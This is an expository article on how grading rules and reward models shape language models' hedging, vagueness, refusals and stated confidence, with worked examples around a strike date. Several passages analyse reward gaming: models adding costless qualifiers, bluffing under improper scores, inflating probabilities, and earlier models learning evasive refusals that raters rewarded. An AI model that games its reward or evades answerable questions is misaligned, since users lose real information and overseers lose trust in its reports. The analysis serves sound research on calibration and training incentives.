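The lists contained more right answers than three separate replies and used between a third and a half as much text, since the model reasons once instead of three times. When Puri and colleagues only instructed the RLCR model to list three diagnoses, without training it further, it found 0.49 right ones per case, fewer than with separate replies.

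The main drawback is in diagnosis, where the first answer was right 12 percentage points less often. This may be because the reward gives a right answer the same credit wherever it appears in the list. The model trained to give one diagnosis is better for a user who will act on only one.

Calibration results were mixed. The calibration error for the first answer was about the same with both methods in diagnosis (0.01 for lists and 0.02 for single answers), lower for lists in programming (0.37 against 0.53), and higher for lists on HotpotQA (0.31 against 0.13). Puri and colleagues traced the HotpotQA result to the model's tendency to make its three confidences add up to 100%. With paragraphs missing, the right answer was on the list less than 30% of the time, so the confidences should usually have added up to far less.

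The reward penalizes this habit. If each of three answers has a 9% chance of being right, stating 33% for each lowers the average reward by about 0.06 compared with stating 9%. But the model rarely produced lists with a low total, so training had little chance to reinforce them. Puri and colleagues leave better exploration to later work. Showing the model some lists with low totals before reinforcement learning might help, and so might adding a fourth entry, "none of these", for the remaining probability.

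## Grading written answers so that vagueness does not pay

An answer such as "1920, 60%" is definite enough for a checker to mark. In ordinary prose, a model can also write "some time in the twentieth century", "1920 or 1980", "possibly 1920, though accounts differ" or "I can't say". Which of these scores best depends on small details of the grading instructions, such as whether an extra candidate answer counts as an error.

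### Vague wording, lists and refusals

The table gives average scores for four answers about the strike, again with a 60% probability on 1920 and 40% on 1980. The first rule gives 1 point to any answer that contains nothing false. The second gives 1 point if the right year appears anywhere in the answer. The third gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for no answer and −1 for a wrong one, and it counts an answer as wrong if any part of it is false.

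| Answer | Nothing false | Contains the right year | Three grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1920" | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| "Some time in the twentieth century" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "1920 or 1980" | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| "I don't know" | 1 | 0 | 0 |

"1920" scores worst of the four answers under the first rule. TruthfulQA (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022), a benchmark of questions that invite popular misconceptions, had a similar problem. A reply such as "no comment" counted as truthful because it asserts nothing false. The benchmark therefore scored informativeness separately and also reported how many answers were both true and informative. Requiring both lowers the refusal's score from 1 to 0 and leaves "1920" at 0.6. But a guess with a 2% chance of being right then scores better on average than "I don't know", so wrong answers also need a penalty.

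Graders who look only for harm also reward refusal. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic reported in their 2022 paper on Constitutional AI that crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, and that an earlier model had learned to give them. They trained the new model to explain its objections instead. They also told the crowdworkers comparing models to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies.

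The second rule rewards lists, since a model that named every year of the century would get full marks. One remedy is to divide the credit by the number of candidates, so that "1920 or 1980" scores 0.5 if either year is correct. A list's expected score is then the average probability of its members, which can't exceed the probability of the most likely one.

### SimpleQA's three grades

The third rule follows the grading scheme of SimpleQA, which Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) described in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. A language model compares each response with a reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. For the question of which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup, the reference answer is Wout Weghorst. A response that names both Weghorst and Virgil van Dijk is marked incorrect, even if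 it expresses uncertainty about van Dijk.

This stops models from gaining by listing candidates, but it also penalizes "1920, 60%; 1980, 40%", which fully describes the model's belief. One of the two years must be wrong, so the response fails whichever strike the question meant. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) changed the rule so that listing several candidates without committing to one counts as not attempted. The bare list then scores 0 instead of −1. Neither version gives credit for accurate percentages.

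Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses and disagreed with the grader on only two, but vague answers are harder to grade consistently. Haas and colleagues looked for difficult cases by having the same grader mark each response ten times with high randomness, then reading the responses whose marks varied most. These included soft refusals. When asked how many years a character in the series *Severance* had worked in his department, one model replied that the show gives no exact number but that it was a very long time. The reference answer is seven. A grader can reasonably call this reply an abstention, or an error because it denies that the show gives the number. If the objective penalizes errors, that choice changes the reward for the kind of reply a designer wants to discourage.

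The way a benchmark combines the grades matters too. SimpleQA's headline figure is an F-score, the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. With N questions, A attempts and C correct answers, it simplifies to

F = 2C/(A + N).

Answering one more question, with probability p of being right, adds 2p on average to the numerator of the F-score and 1 to its denominator, so it raises the score if p is above half the current score, F/2. Gemini 2.5 Pro led SimpleQA Verified with an F-score of 55.6%, so a guess would raise its expected score if the chance of being right was above about 28%. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the F-score can reward guessing and suggest a fixed penalty for errors instead.

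Counting only attempted questions has the opposite effect, because a model can get 100% by answering one easy question and declining the rest. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a set of factuality benchmarks, reports both plain accuracy and accuracy on attempted questions. It notes that plain accuracy rewards guessing, while accuracy on attempted questions rewards "hedging". Its "hedging rate" is the percentage of questions not attempted, so it counts both honest and evasive abstentions.

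### Qualifiers that cost nothing

Suppose a lenient grader gives "possibly 1920" 1 point if it is right and 0, the same as no answer, if it is wrong, but deducts 1 point for an unqualified wrong answer. If the model is 60% sure of the date, "1920" scores 0.2 on average and "possibly 1920" scores 0.6. The qualifier raises the average score whenever the model is less than certain, so a model trained this way would add it to every answer, and readers could learn nothing from it.

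SimpleQA's grader ignores qualifiers, which removes the reward for hedging but also gives the model no reason to use qualifiers informatively. For a qualifier to carry information, it has to lower the score of a right answer and reduce the penalty for a wrong one. One possible set of scores is 1 for a plain right answer, 0.6 for a qualified right answer, 0 for no answer, −0.4 for a qualified wrong answer and −2 for a plain wrong answer.

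| Chance that 1920 is right | "1920" | "Probably 1920" | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −1.1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 60% | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 95% | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0 |

The best answer is "I don't know" when confidence in 1920 is below 40%, "probably 1920" from 40% to 80%, and plain "1920" above 80%. Like the safe rewards for stated confidence, these scores are a weighted sum of abstention schemes, with thresholds of 40% (weight 0.6) and 80% (weight 0.4).

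In May 2024, OpenAI ranked the five outcomes in this order in the first version of its Model Spec, the published rules for its models' behaviour. In 2025 it added a rule of thumb that a model should mention uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, change what the user does. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks Claude to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has, and generally not to be deliberately vague. Claude may openly decline to answer, which Anthropic does not regard as vagueness. Anthropic also lists needless caveats as a sign of excessive caution.

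These rules describe the committed honest answer well, but a ranking doesn't determine how confident the model must be to prefer each answer. If the penalty for a plain wrong answer were 0.5 instead of 2, the ranking would be the same, but "1920" would beat "probably 1920" whenever the model's confidence in that date was above 20%. The model would never have a reason to write "probably", because at 20% or below the best answer is still "I don't know".

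Recent measurements suggest that models' qualifiers are somewhat informative but too rare. According to *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75% of models' wrong answers had no qualifier. Qualified answers were wrong 64% of the time and unqualified ones 40%. Given one right and one wrong answer, a reader going by the wording alone would pick the right one 56% of the time, only slightly better than chance. In *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), a Qwen model's answers were right 80% of the time when it wrote phrases like "I am confident", 42% with "likely" and 28% with "possibly". More confident wording went with higher accuracy, but the model used no such phrase in 67% of its answers.

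### What raters and judges reward

Reward models learn from people's judgements, and people treat expressed doubt as a reason to reject a statement, often without being able to tell whether the doubt is justified. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which a system added hedges to a partner's statements when it estimated that uncertainty was high. Acceptance of the wrong statements it flagged fell from 57% to 41%, while acceptance of the correct statements it flagged by mistake fell from 87% to 49%. The study was small and found no significant overall difference between statements with and without these hedges. But if developers used acceptance as a reward, a model trained on results like these would learn to leave out its doubts.

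People also hedge for reasons other than doubt. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reviews evidence that speakers hedge more with people of higher status, and that hedging helps them avoid social penalties and keep their credibility if they turn out to be wrong. Hedging conventions also differ between languages. According to *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), 80% of GPT-4o's confidence markers in Mandarin strengthened the claim, compared with 42% in English. In Japanese, most weakened it. A designer who converts words into probabilities therefore can't use the same conversion table for every language.

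AI judges follow their instructions, and the instructions for scoring hedges conflict. The rubric in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) awards up to four points for phrases such as "I think" and "it depends", excluding empty filler, because they make a disagreement less hostile. *Jagged Judges* (2026) counts caveats and opposing arguments as hedging on a five-point scale, where the top score means that the reader can hardly find a position. Both ratings have legitimate uses, but neither checks whether the wording matches how likely the claim is to be true. *MetaFaith* (2025) includes a prompt for rating how decisive a statement sounds, which gives the maximum score, 1.0, to a response that avoids the question. Using that rating to reward commitment would therefore reward refusals.

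In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o answer 100 questions about research on language processing with pairs of answers that differed mainly in vagueness. One answer made a few specific claims and the other made many broad ones. Four reward models preferred the vague version about 61% of the time and disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs. Three commercial models acting as judges also favoured vagueness more than people did. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that the people who labelled the training data may have marked vague statements down less because such statements are harder to prove false.

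Raters may mark down "probably", while reward models give broad claims higher scores. The answer that scores best may therefore be a confident generality that expresses no doubt and says almost nothing that could turn out wrong.

Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced the preference for vagueness by changing the reward models' training data. They took existing pairs in which neither answer was vague, made the losing answer vaguer, and added the new pair with the same winner. After further training on such pairs for vagueness, jargon and length, the reward models chose the vague answer 38.5% of the time, and their scores on a general test of reward models fell by only about 0.9%. The method takes few resources and the improvement is large, but the vague answer loses in every added pair. A reward model could learn that vagueness is always bad, even where the evidence supports nothing more precise.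 Similar training against flattery overcorrected, and the reward models' disagreement with people rose from 40.6% to 44.4%.

### Similarity scores and the average answer

Another common grader measures how similar an answer is to a reference text. If S(y′, y) is the similarity between answer y′ and a true answer y, the optimal report is

the y′ that maximises the average of S(y′, Y) over the belief about Y.

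Choosing an answer this way is called minimum Bayes risk decoding. Wang and Holmes (2024), in *On Subjective Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration in Natural Language Generation*, point out that when the answers are numbers and the loss is squared error, the lowest achievable risk is the variance, which is the same result as for the strike years. The chosen text is the one closest on average to the model's plausible answers, so it is the text equivalent of a mean.

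A simple example is a word-overlap score, calculated as twice the number of words that two texts share, divided by the total number of words in both. In this example, the reference reads either "The strike was in 1920" or "The strike was in 1980".

| Answer | 60% for 1920, 40% for 1980 | Five equally likely years |
|---|---|---|
| "The strike was in 1920" | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| "The strike was in" | 0.89 | 0.89 |
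| "The strike was in 1920 or 1980" | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 |

A wrong year still scores 0.8 because the other four words match. With five equally likely years, the best of these answers leaves the year out. In general, if a vague answer scores v whatever the truth is, a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores s, committing pays only when its chance of being right is above

(v − s)/(1 − s).

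This is the formula for the abstention threshold, with the vague answer in place of "I don't know". Here it gives 44%. To remove the reward for vagueness, the designer has to lower v, for example by extracting the year from each answer and comparing only the years. The sentence without a year then scores 0.

Comparing meanings instead of words doesn't remove the averaging. Many systems represent a text as an embedding, a long list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann (2026) prove in *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* that if embeddings are scaled to length 1 and compared by the angle between them, the optimal report is the average embedding, rescaled to length 1. The average of the embeddings of two specific claims may be close to neither, and may not match any sensible sentence.

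For answers that consist of several items, such as the facts in a summary, Tomov and colleagues count the items by which two answers differ. The best answer then includes every item that appears in at least half of the plausible answers. Suppose a model writes ten short biographies of the same person. All ten contain the same three facts, and each adds one detail that the others lack. The rule keeps the three facts and drops all ten details.

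That is an improvement if the details are made up, since made-up details tend to vary between attempts. Tomov and colleagues found that answers built this way consistently beat standard decoding methods in question answering, summarization and translation. In translation, many wordings express the same meaning, so a central one is usually safe. But samples can also differ when their details are correct. Wang and Holmes describe a model that is certain of an answer and of many independent supporting facts, but includes different facts each time. Majority voting on those facts would remove true and useful information and leave generic text.

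The rule can even make it optimal to give no answer. If three years have probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%, the optimal list of years is empty because none reaches one half. When exactly one answer is right, exact match on the extracted answer is the better choice.

### Scoring the reader's forecast

A grader can avoid judging the wording altogether by scoring what a reader learns from it. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, call a model linguistically calibrated if people who read its text can make calibrated forecasts about related questions. The model writes a text z, and a reader then gets a question x and assigns probabilities f to the possible answers. Once the true answer y is known, the model's reward is

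log f(y).

This is the logarithmic score of the reader's forecast instead of the model's own. On average, it is highest when the text leads the reader to the belief that the model's information supports.

A hypothetical reader can illustrate how this affects each kind of hedge. He knows only that the strike took place between 1801 and 2000. He believes the text and spreads any remaining probability evenly over the other years.

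| Text | Average reward |
|---|---|
| "1920, no question" | Minus infinity |
| "I don't know" | −5.3 |
| "Some time in the twentieth century" | −4.6 |
| "1920, 60% likely" | −2.8 |
| "1920 or 1980" | −0.69 |
| "1920, 60%; 1980, 40%" | −0.67 |

The vague answer gets some credit because it rules out a century, which earns nothing under SimpleQA's grades. The list does well because it gives the reader most of the model's information. It falls further behind the answer with percentages when the odds are uneven. If 1920 had a 90% chance, the bare list would still earn −0.69, while the answer with percentages would earn −0.33.

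Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B, a small open model, in two stages. First, the model wrote many paragraphs on each topic, and a larger model merged them into one that stated confidence in each claim based on how often it appeared. If 90% of the paragraphs gave one answer and 5% gave another, the merged paragraph would report roughly those chances. The small model learned to imitate these summaries, so it could already express a range of confidence levels when the second stage, reinforcement learning, began.

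The second stage used the reward above. Human readers would have been too slow, so Band and colleagues trained two networks to imitate a reader. One extracts the candidate answers from a text, and the other assigns a probability to each. Because the second network rates each answer separately, its probabilities can add up to more than 100%, and a model could exploit this by making every candidate sound likely. The reward therefore subtracts λ times the difference between the total and 1. If the probabilities start at a total of 1, multiplying them all by a factor k above 1 adds log k to the reward and subtracts λ(k − 1). Since log k is never more than k − 1, this lowers the reward for any λ above 1.

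Human readers, told to ignore what they already knew, then tested the result on trivia questions. Compared with people who read texts from a model trained only for factual accuracy, they made forecasts that were much better calibrated and at least as accurate. With simulated readers, the improvement carried over to science and biomedical questions, as well as to biographies, which the model had not trained on. The confidence statements covered a wide range, so the model wasn't giving its average accuracy every time.

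One sample biography of the Formula 1 engineer Rory Byrne gives percentages for which teams he worked for, then states with certainty that he "has had a profound impact" on the sport's cars. The training questions asked for specific facts, so a sentence like that probably never affected a forecast or the reward. To discourage such filler, a designer has to include questions about it or penalize length.

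Later methods score individual statements or allow for different readings of the same phrase. *LoVeC* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to attach a confidence score to each factual statement in a long answer. It doesn't penalize a false statement if the model gives it a low score, which makes errors easier to find but leaves them in the text. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) represents a phrase such as "fairly likely" as the range of probabilities readers might take it to mean, and rewrites finished answers so that their wording matches the evidence. Using a range addresses a weakness of relying on a single simulated reader, who may understand "likely" differently from actual readers.

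### The Distributional Correctness Score

Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, proposes a score for multiple-choice questions that distinguishes doubt spread over wrong answers from doubt expressed as "I don't know". The model assigns a probability to every option, including an explicit "I don't know". With c for the probability on the correct answer, w for the total on wrong answers and d for the probability on "I don't know", the basic version is

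(c − w)(1 − d).

Suppose two models each put 40% on the correct answer. The first puts 59% on wrong answers and 1% on "I don't know", and scores −0.19. The second puts 21% on wrong answers and 39% on "I don't know", and scores +0.12. Ordinary accuracy is the same for both. If the probability on the correct answer stays fixed, moving probability from wrong answers to "I don't know" always raises the score.

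Burns tested six small models on 12 benchmarks. On half the benchmarks, every model had a negative average. The highest average was 0.19, for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. The model's accuracy on that test was 68%.

As a training objective, the score would reward bluffing. Suppose that, given the model's information, 1920 has a 60% chance of being correct and 1980 has a 40% chance. Reporting those probabilities earns 0.6 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.04 on average, while putting 100% on 1920 earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If no answer has at least a 50% chance, the best report is 100% on "I don't know". The best report therefore always puts 100% on one option, and a model trained to produce it would behave as if errors carried a fixed penalty. Changing the weights on c and w moves the 50% threshold, but the best report still puts 100% on one option.

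Burns acknowledges that the score is not a proper scoring rule and argues that it shouldn't be. The questions have fixed answers, so he thinks there is no true frequency for a model to report, and he aims to measure trustworthy behaviour instead. I don't think this justifies giving up honest probabilities. The date of the strike is fixed, but the model's information about it is incomplete, and 60% describes that information. With four equally plausible options, an honest 25% on each scores −0.5, so a negative benchmark average can reflect evenly spread doubt as well as confident error. The score is more useful for comparing how existing models distribute their doubt than for training them.

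### When less specific is more honest

A rule against vagueness can punish honesty, because "around 1920" may be all that a model's information supports.

*Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, a 2025 conference paper by Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, presents a method for making claims only as specific as the evidence allows. They sample 100 answers to a question and group those with the same meaning. Starting with the most common answer, they add the others in order of closeness to it, producing a series of increasingly large sets. For each set, a language model writes a claim that fits the answers inside it and excludes those outside. They then use a separate collection of questions with known answers to choose the set size needed for a given rate of true claims. This rate is guaranteed only on average across questions, not for each answer.

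When asked where the performer Pepi Litman was born, the model first answered Kiev, which is wrong. The next version of the answer, a major cultural centre in central or eastern Ukraine, was also wrong. The third, a major cultural and historical centre of Ukraine, was right.

On SimpleQA, this let a small Llama model produce a higher share of true claims than GPT-4o, which had answered 38% of the questions correctly. The comparison favors the small model, because Jiang and colleagues changed the grading to accept any relevant claim consistent with the reference answer, and its claims were less specific. Informativeness, by their own measure, fell steadily as the share of true claims rose. When they simply told a model to rewrite its answers more cautiously, the answers quickly became uninformative. Band and colleagues saw a related effect in the biographies their models wrote, where the first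 stage of training raised accuracy above that of the model trained for factuality. They attribute this to a higher proportion of less precise claims, which still counted as correct.

Grading for accuracy alone can't separate an honest approximation from an evasive one, but grading for detail as well can. Suppose a true claim earns 1 point for the exact year, 0.7 for a five-year range and 0.1 for the century, and any false claim loses 1 point. All three models below assign probability 1 to the century.

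| Belief | "1920" | "1918 to 1922" | "The twentieth century" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% on 1920, 97% on 1918–22 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| 30% on 1920, 90% on 1918–22 | −0.40 | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| 1% on 1920, 5% on 1918–22 | −0.98 | −0.92 | 0.10 |

Each model scores highest by making the most specific claim that its information supports well. "The twentieth century" is an honest answer and the best one for the third model, but giving it loses the first model 0.80.

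The rewards for detail are arbitrary, and a poor choice would teach the model to bluff or be vague. Scoring the reader's forecast removes the need to set these rewards by hand. For the imaginary reader above, a model with the second belief scores about −2.3 by writing "1918 to 1922, 90% likely" and −4.3 by writing "1920, 30% likely". The less specific answer scores better in this case because it gives the reader more information.

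## Reward models that average over disagreement

Scoring a reader's forecast requires questions with known answers. Many requests to a chatbot have no known answer, so developers train a reward model on people's judgements instead. When people disagree, a reward model that gives each answer a single score has to merge their opinions, and an answer that is nobody's favourite can get the highest score.

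### Fitting a single score

If raters mark answers on a numerical scale, such as 0 to 4, a developer can fit the reward model by regression. The model reads a question and an answer and outputs a score r, and the loss is the squared difference between r and each rater's mark. The mean of the raters' marks is the score that minimizes the average loss.

More often, raters only say which of two answers is better. The usual way to turn such comparisons into scores is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. It assumes that answer 1 beats answer 2 with probability

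σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

Two responses with equal scores each have an even chance of winning, and a response that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73% chance. The loss for each comparison is −log σ(winner's score − loser's score). This is the log loss of the predicted result, so training moves the predicted win rates towards the observed ones.

Neither method gives the reward model the rater's identity. If two raters disagree about the same answer, the model receives identical inputs with conflicting labels.

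### Two groups and a noncommittal answer

Suppose people ask a chatbot whether a cat or a dog is the better pet for a small flat. Answer A recommends a cat, answer B recommends a dog, and answer C says it depends on the owner. Half the raters are cat people, who value A at 1 and B at 0. The other half are dog people, who value A at 0 and B at 1. Both groups value C at 0.6.

Regression gives A and B a score of 0.5 each and C a score of 0.6, so C wins.

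For comparisons, assume that each rater chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula, with the difference in value multiplied by a scale of 4. With a larger scale, raters more consistently pick the answer they value more. Cat people then choose C over A with probability σ(4 × (0.6 − 1)), or 17%, and dog people with probability σ(4 × 0.6), or 92%. On average, C beats A 54.24% of the time. It beats B equally often, and A and B are even, so the fitted score for C is higher than the others by log(0.5424/0.4576), or about 0.17.

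That lead is small, but reinforcement learning can amplify it. Developers usually maximise the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. With a penalty weight of τ, the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/τ), where r is the answer's score, and rescales the results to sum to 1. If the three answers start out equally likely, the trained model gives C 73% of the time at τ = 0.1 and over 99.9% of the time at τ = 0.02.

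Storing only the majority vote makes C's lead larger. With enough raters for each pair, C's 54% becomes a recorded win nearly every time. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) says that typical alignment datasets store only the majority vote.

If both groups value C at only 0.4, C beats A 46% of the time. C then scores lowest under both methods, so training favours a committed answer.

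In general, regression gives a noncommittal answer the top score if its average value across raters is higher than that of every committed answer. Suppose a share s of raters values committed answer A at 1 and committed answer B at 0, the rest value A at 0 and B at 1, and everyone values the noncommittal answer C at v. C wins if v is above both s and 1 − s. This is like the threshold for abstaining, except that the share of raters who agree replaces the probability of being right. Under Bradley-Terry, C gets the top score if it wins a larger share of its comparisons than any other answer does. The two conditions give the same result in the pet example, but they can give different results in other cases.

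### Hidden context and Borda count

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) analysed the effects of hidden context, which is anything that affects raters' judgements but is missing from the reward model's input. Hidden context can be the rater's identity, or the instructions raters were given if a developer combines judgements of helpfulness with judgements of harmlessness.

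They proved that Bradley-Terry training then ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that here means the average share of raters who prefer an answer to each alternative. At the lowest loss, the slope with respect to every score is zero. If raters compare all pairs equally often, this gives, for each answer a,

sum over c of σ(r_a − r_c) = sum over c of p(a, c),

where c runs over the other answers and p(a, c) is the share of raters who choose a over c. The left side is the number of wins that the scores predict and the right side is the actual number. Predicted wins rise with r_a, so an answer that wins more often must have a higher score.

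When a rater compares two answers, the preferred one gains at most one vote, however much the choice matters to the rater. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a college-advice chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. These users slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, while a minority badly needs that information. Regression on how much users value each answer would keep the information, but training on Bradley-Terry scores would lead the chatbot to omit it.

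Borda count can also reward a compromise that regression would reject. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, call this "mediocrity promotion" and illustrate it with three equal-sized groups rating summaries.

| Summary | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
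| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average value, but at a scale of 1 it wins slightly more than half of its comparisons, so it gets the highest score. If raters always picked the summary they valued more, the medium summary would win two thirds of its comparisons.

More consistent choices can also make a compromise answer lose. Suppose 60% of raters want A, 40% want B, and everyone values the compromise, C, at 0.9. At a scale of 4, C beats A 63% of the time. If every rater always picks the answer she values more, A beats C 60% of the time, although C is worth 0.9 on average and A only 0.6. This happens because perfectly consistent choices don't show whether a preference is slight or strong.

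The result also depends on which answers the developer compares. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, raising the share of a third answer among the alternatives from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two. They found similar effects in Pew Research Center surveys. In one, 5,101 Americans said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle, choosing from four options between "very likely" and "not at all likely". Borda count put the third option first, although it was only the second or third choice of each political group. Averaging the values put "not at all likely" first. They selected this question as an illustration, but they report similar discrepancies in other Pew surveys.

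Collecting more comparisons of the same kind doesn't solve this. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculated that if each user makes one comparison, at a scale of 4, no method can guarantee more than about 48% of the best achievable average value.

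Gölz and colleagues also found that Nash learning, which looks for a mix of answers that no rival mix beats in head-to-head votes, has the best possible guarantee. Standard training on Bradley-Terry scores can do much worse, especially when the policy has to stay close to the original model. But Nash learning would also choose C in the pet example, because C beats both rivals. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses how long raters take to choose as a measure of how strongly they feel, so that it can estimate the average value from anonymous choices. That estimate would correct the ranking of the summaries, but C would still win in the pet example because its average value is the highest.

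### Differences of taste and errors of fact

C may be the right answer about pets. Users each know which animal they would enjoy, and a chatbot that has to give everyone the same answer does better with C, which is worth 0.6 to every user, than with A, which is worth nothing to half of them. C also isn't evasive if the chatbot knows nothing about the user. An answer that says what the choice depends on, such as how long the owner is out each day, might be worth more than 0.6 to both groups.

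Now suppose the question is when the factory strike took place, and the documents show that it was 1920. Half the raters know this, half wrongly believe it was 1980, and C says that accounts differ. If the raters value the three answers as before, the reward model receives the same votes and again scores C highest, but this time the disagreement it averages over comes from a factual mistake. A user who wants the date learns it only from A. If the chatbot's own information points clearly to 1920, C is an evasive hedge.

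Real ratings don't separate the two cases either. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He et al., 2026) examines HelpSteer2-Disagreements, a dataset in which several people rate each answer from 0 to 4. Helpfulness ratings differed by at least two points on 43% of answers, and correctness ratings did on 42%. For each quality, about 24% of answers received both low and high ratings.

*Diverging Preferences* (2024) traces much of the disagreement between raters to differences in perspective, so not all of it should be treated as noise. For errors of fact, a developer can try to estimate which raters are reliable. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) learns the reward together with each rater's reliability, which may vary with the context. This matters because, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points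 out, the same person may judge some kinds of prompt well and others badly. But if most raters share a misconception, the few who are right may look unreliable. Where a reference answer or a checker exists, it is safer to score facts with that and use the reward model only for matters of taste.

### Predicting a spread of scores

A reward model can also predict a distribution of values for each answer, so that its output reflects disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one version that outputs a mean and a variance, and another that outputs a probability for each of several evenly spaced values. In both, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a value drawn for the preferred answer exceeds one drawn for the other.

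They tested these models on data that mixed judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness without marking which was which. In a mean-and-variance model trained on helpfulness alone, the text of the answers explained a 0.89 share of the variation in value. The share was 0.77 for harmlessness alone and 0.53 for the mixture. A developer can use such a drop as a sign that the input is missing something relevant.

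Comparisons alone don't determine both the mean and the spread, however. If answer i has mean mᵢ and standard deviation sᵢ, the probability that answer 1 beats answer 2 is

Φ((m₁ − m₂)/√(s₁² + s₂²)),

where Φ is the cumulative probability of a standard bell curve. Doubling every mean and every standard deviation changes nothing. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, fix the scale with two extra labels per answer, which record whether it passes a low and a high quality threshold. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and that 84% of raters would pass the answer at the low one and 50% at the high one. On a bell curve, the low threshold is then one standard deviation below the mean and the high threshold is at the mean, so the mean and the standard deviation are both 1.

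When 3-billion-parameter models were trained on MultiPref, a set of human comparisons, the new method reached 78% to 82% accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench, compared with 72% for Bradley-Terry. The extra labels came from another reward model or from AI judges, so some of the gain may come from copying those models' knowledge rather than from modelling the spread. On a second benchmark, the plain Bradley-Terry model trained on the same data scored 59%, slightly above the new method's 56% to 58%, but the new method did better there with the other three training sets.

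A bell curve also can't represent the pet example. With a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, it makes 0.5 the most likely value for A, although no rater holds that value. Wang and colleagues avoid this with a small diffusion model that turns random noise into possible scores. They train it on ratings or, in another version, on comparisons with an added Bradley-Terry loss. The model detects disagreement, but with many false alarms. Its predictions had more than one peak for 63% of answers with both low and high helpfulness marks, and for 38% of answers on which the marks differed by at most one point.

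Across several benchmarks, its average accuracy was 66.2%, compared with 62.3% for a single-score model that Wang and colleagues describe as matched in data and underlying language model. A model that predicts a mean and variance reached 66.1%, and a single-score model of similar size but with different training data reached 76.9%. Training data therefore seem to matter more than output format for picking the better answer. The spread of predicted scores was more useful for spotting unreliable choices. When Wang and colleagues set aside the 30% of decisions whose predicted scores overlapped most, accuracy on the rest was 4.6 to 7.3 points higher on one benchmark and 2.8 points higher on another.

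Halpern and colleagues train several reward models, each with its own consistent ranking, and weight them so that their votes match the split among raters. They train each new model to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Two to four models were enough to beat any single model that always predicts a unanimous vote. This is a weak comparison, because a single Bradley-Terry model can also predict a 50/50 split. The models don't correspond to real groups of people. Nobody can recover those groups from anonymous votes, because infinitely many different populations could produce the same votes.

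Some reward models estimate a different kind of uncertainty, which comes from limited training data. More data would reduce it, but people with different preferences would still disagree. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares methods that output a score r and an uncertainty u of this kind, then combine them into a cautious score, r − βu, where a larger β means more caution. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) tests for both kinds of uncertainty by reversing some training labels to imitate disagreement and by using unfamiliar inputs. Two earlier methods gave about the same uncertainty for familiar and unfamiliar subjects.

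### What the policy maximises

Predicting the whole distribution doesn't by itself change what a chatbot learns to write, because reinforcement learning still needs one number per answer. Wang and colleagues' standard score, for example, is the mean of 32 samples. The table gives the reward in the pet example under four choices.

| The policy maximises | A | C, if valued at 0.6 | C, if valued at 0.4 |
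|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Mean − 0.4 × standard deviation | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 10th percentile | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Value to cat people | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

With the mean, the hedged answer C wins if its value is above 0.5, as in the original result. Subtracting part of the standard deviation lowers that threshold to 0.3. With the 10th percentile, C wins at any value above zero, because every committed answer displeases somebody. A pessimistic score can therefore favour hedging even where the mean would favour a committed answer.

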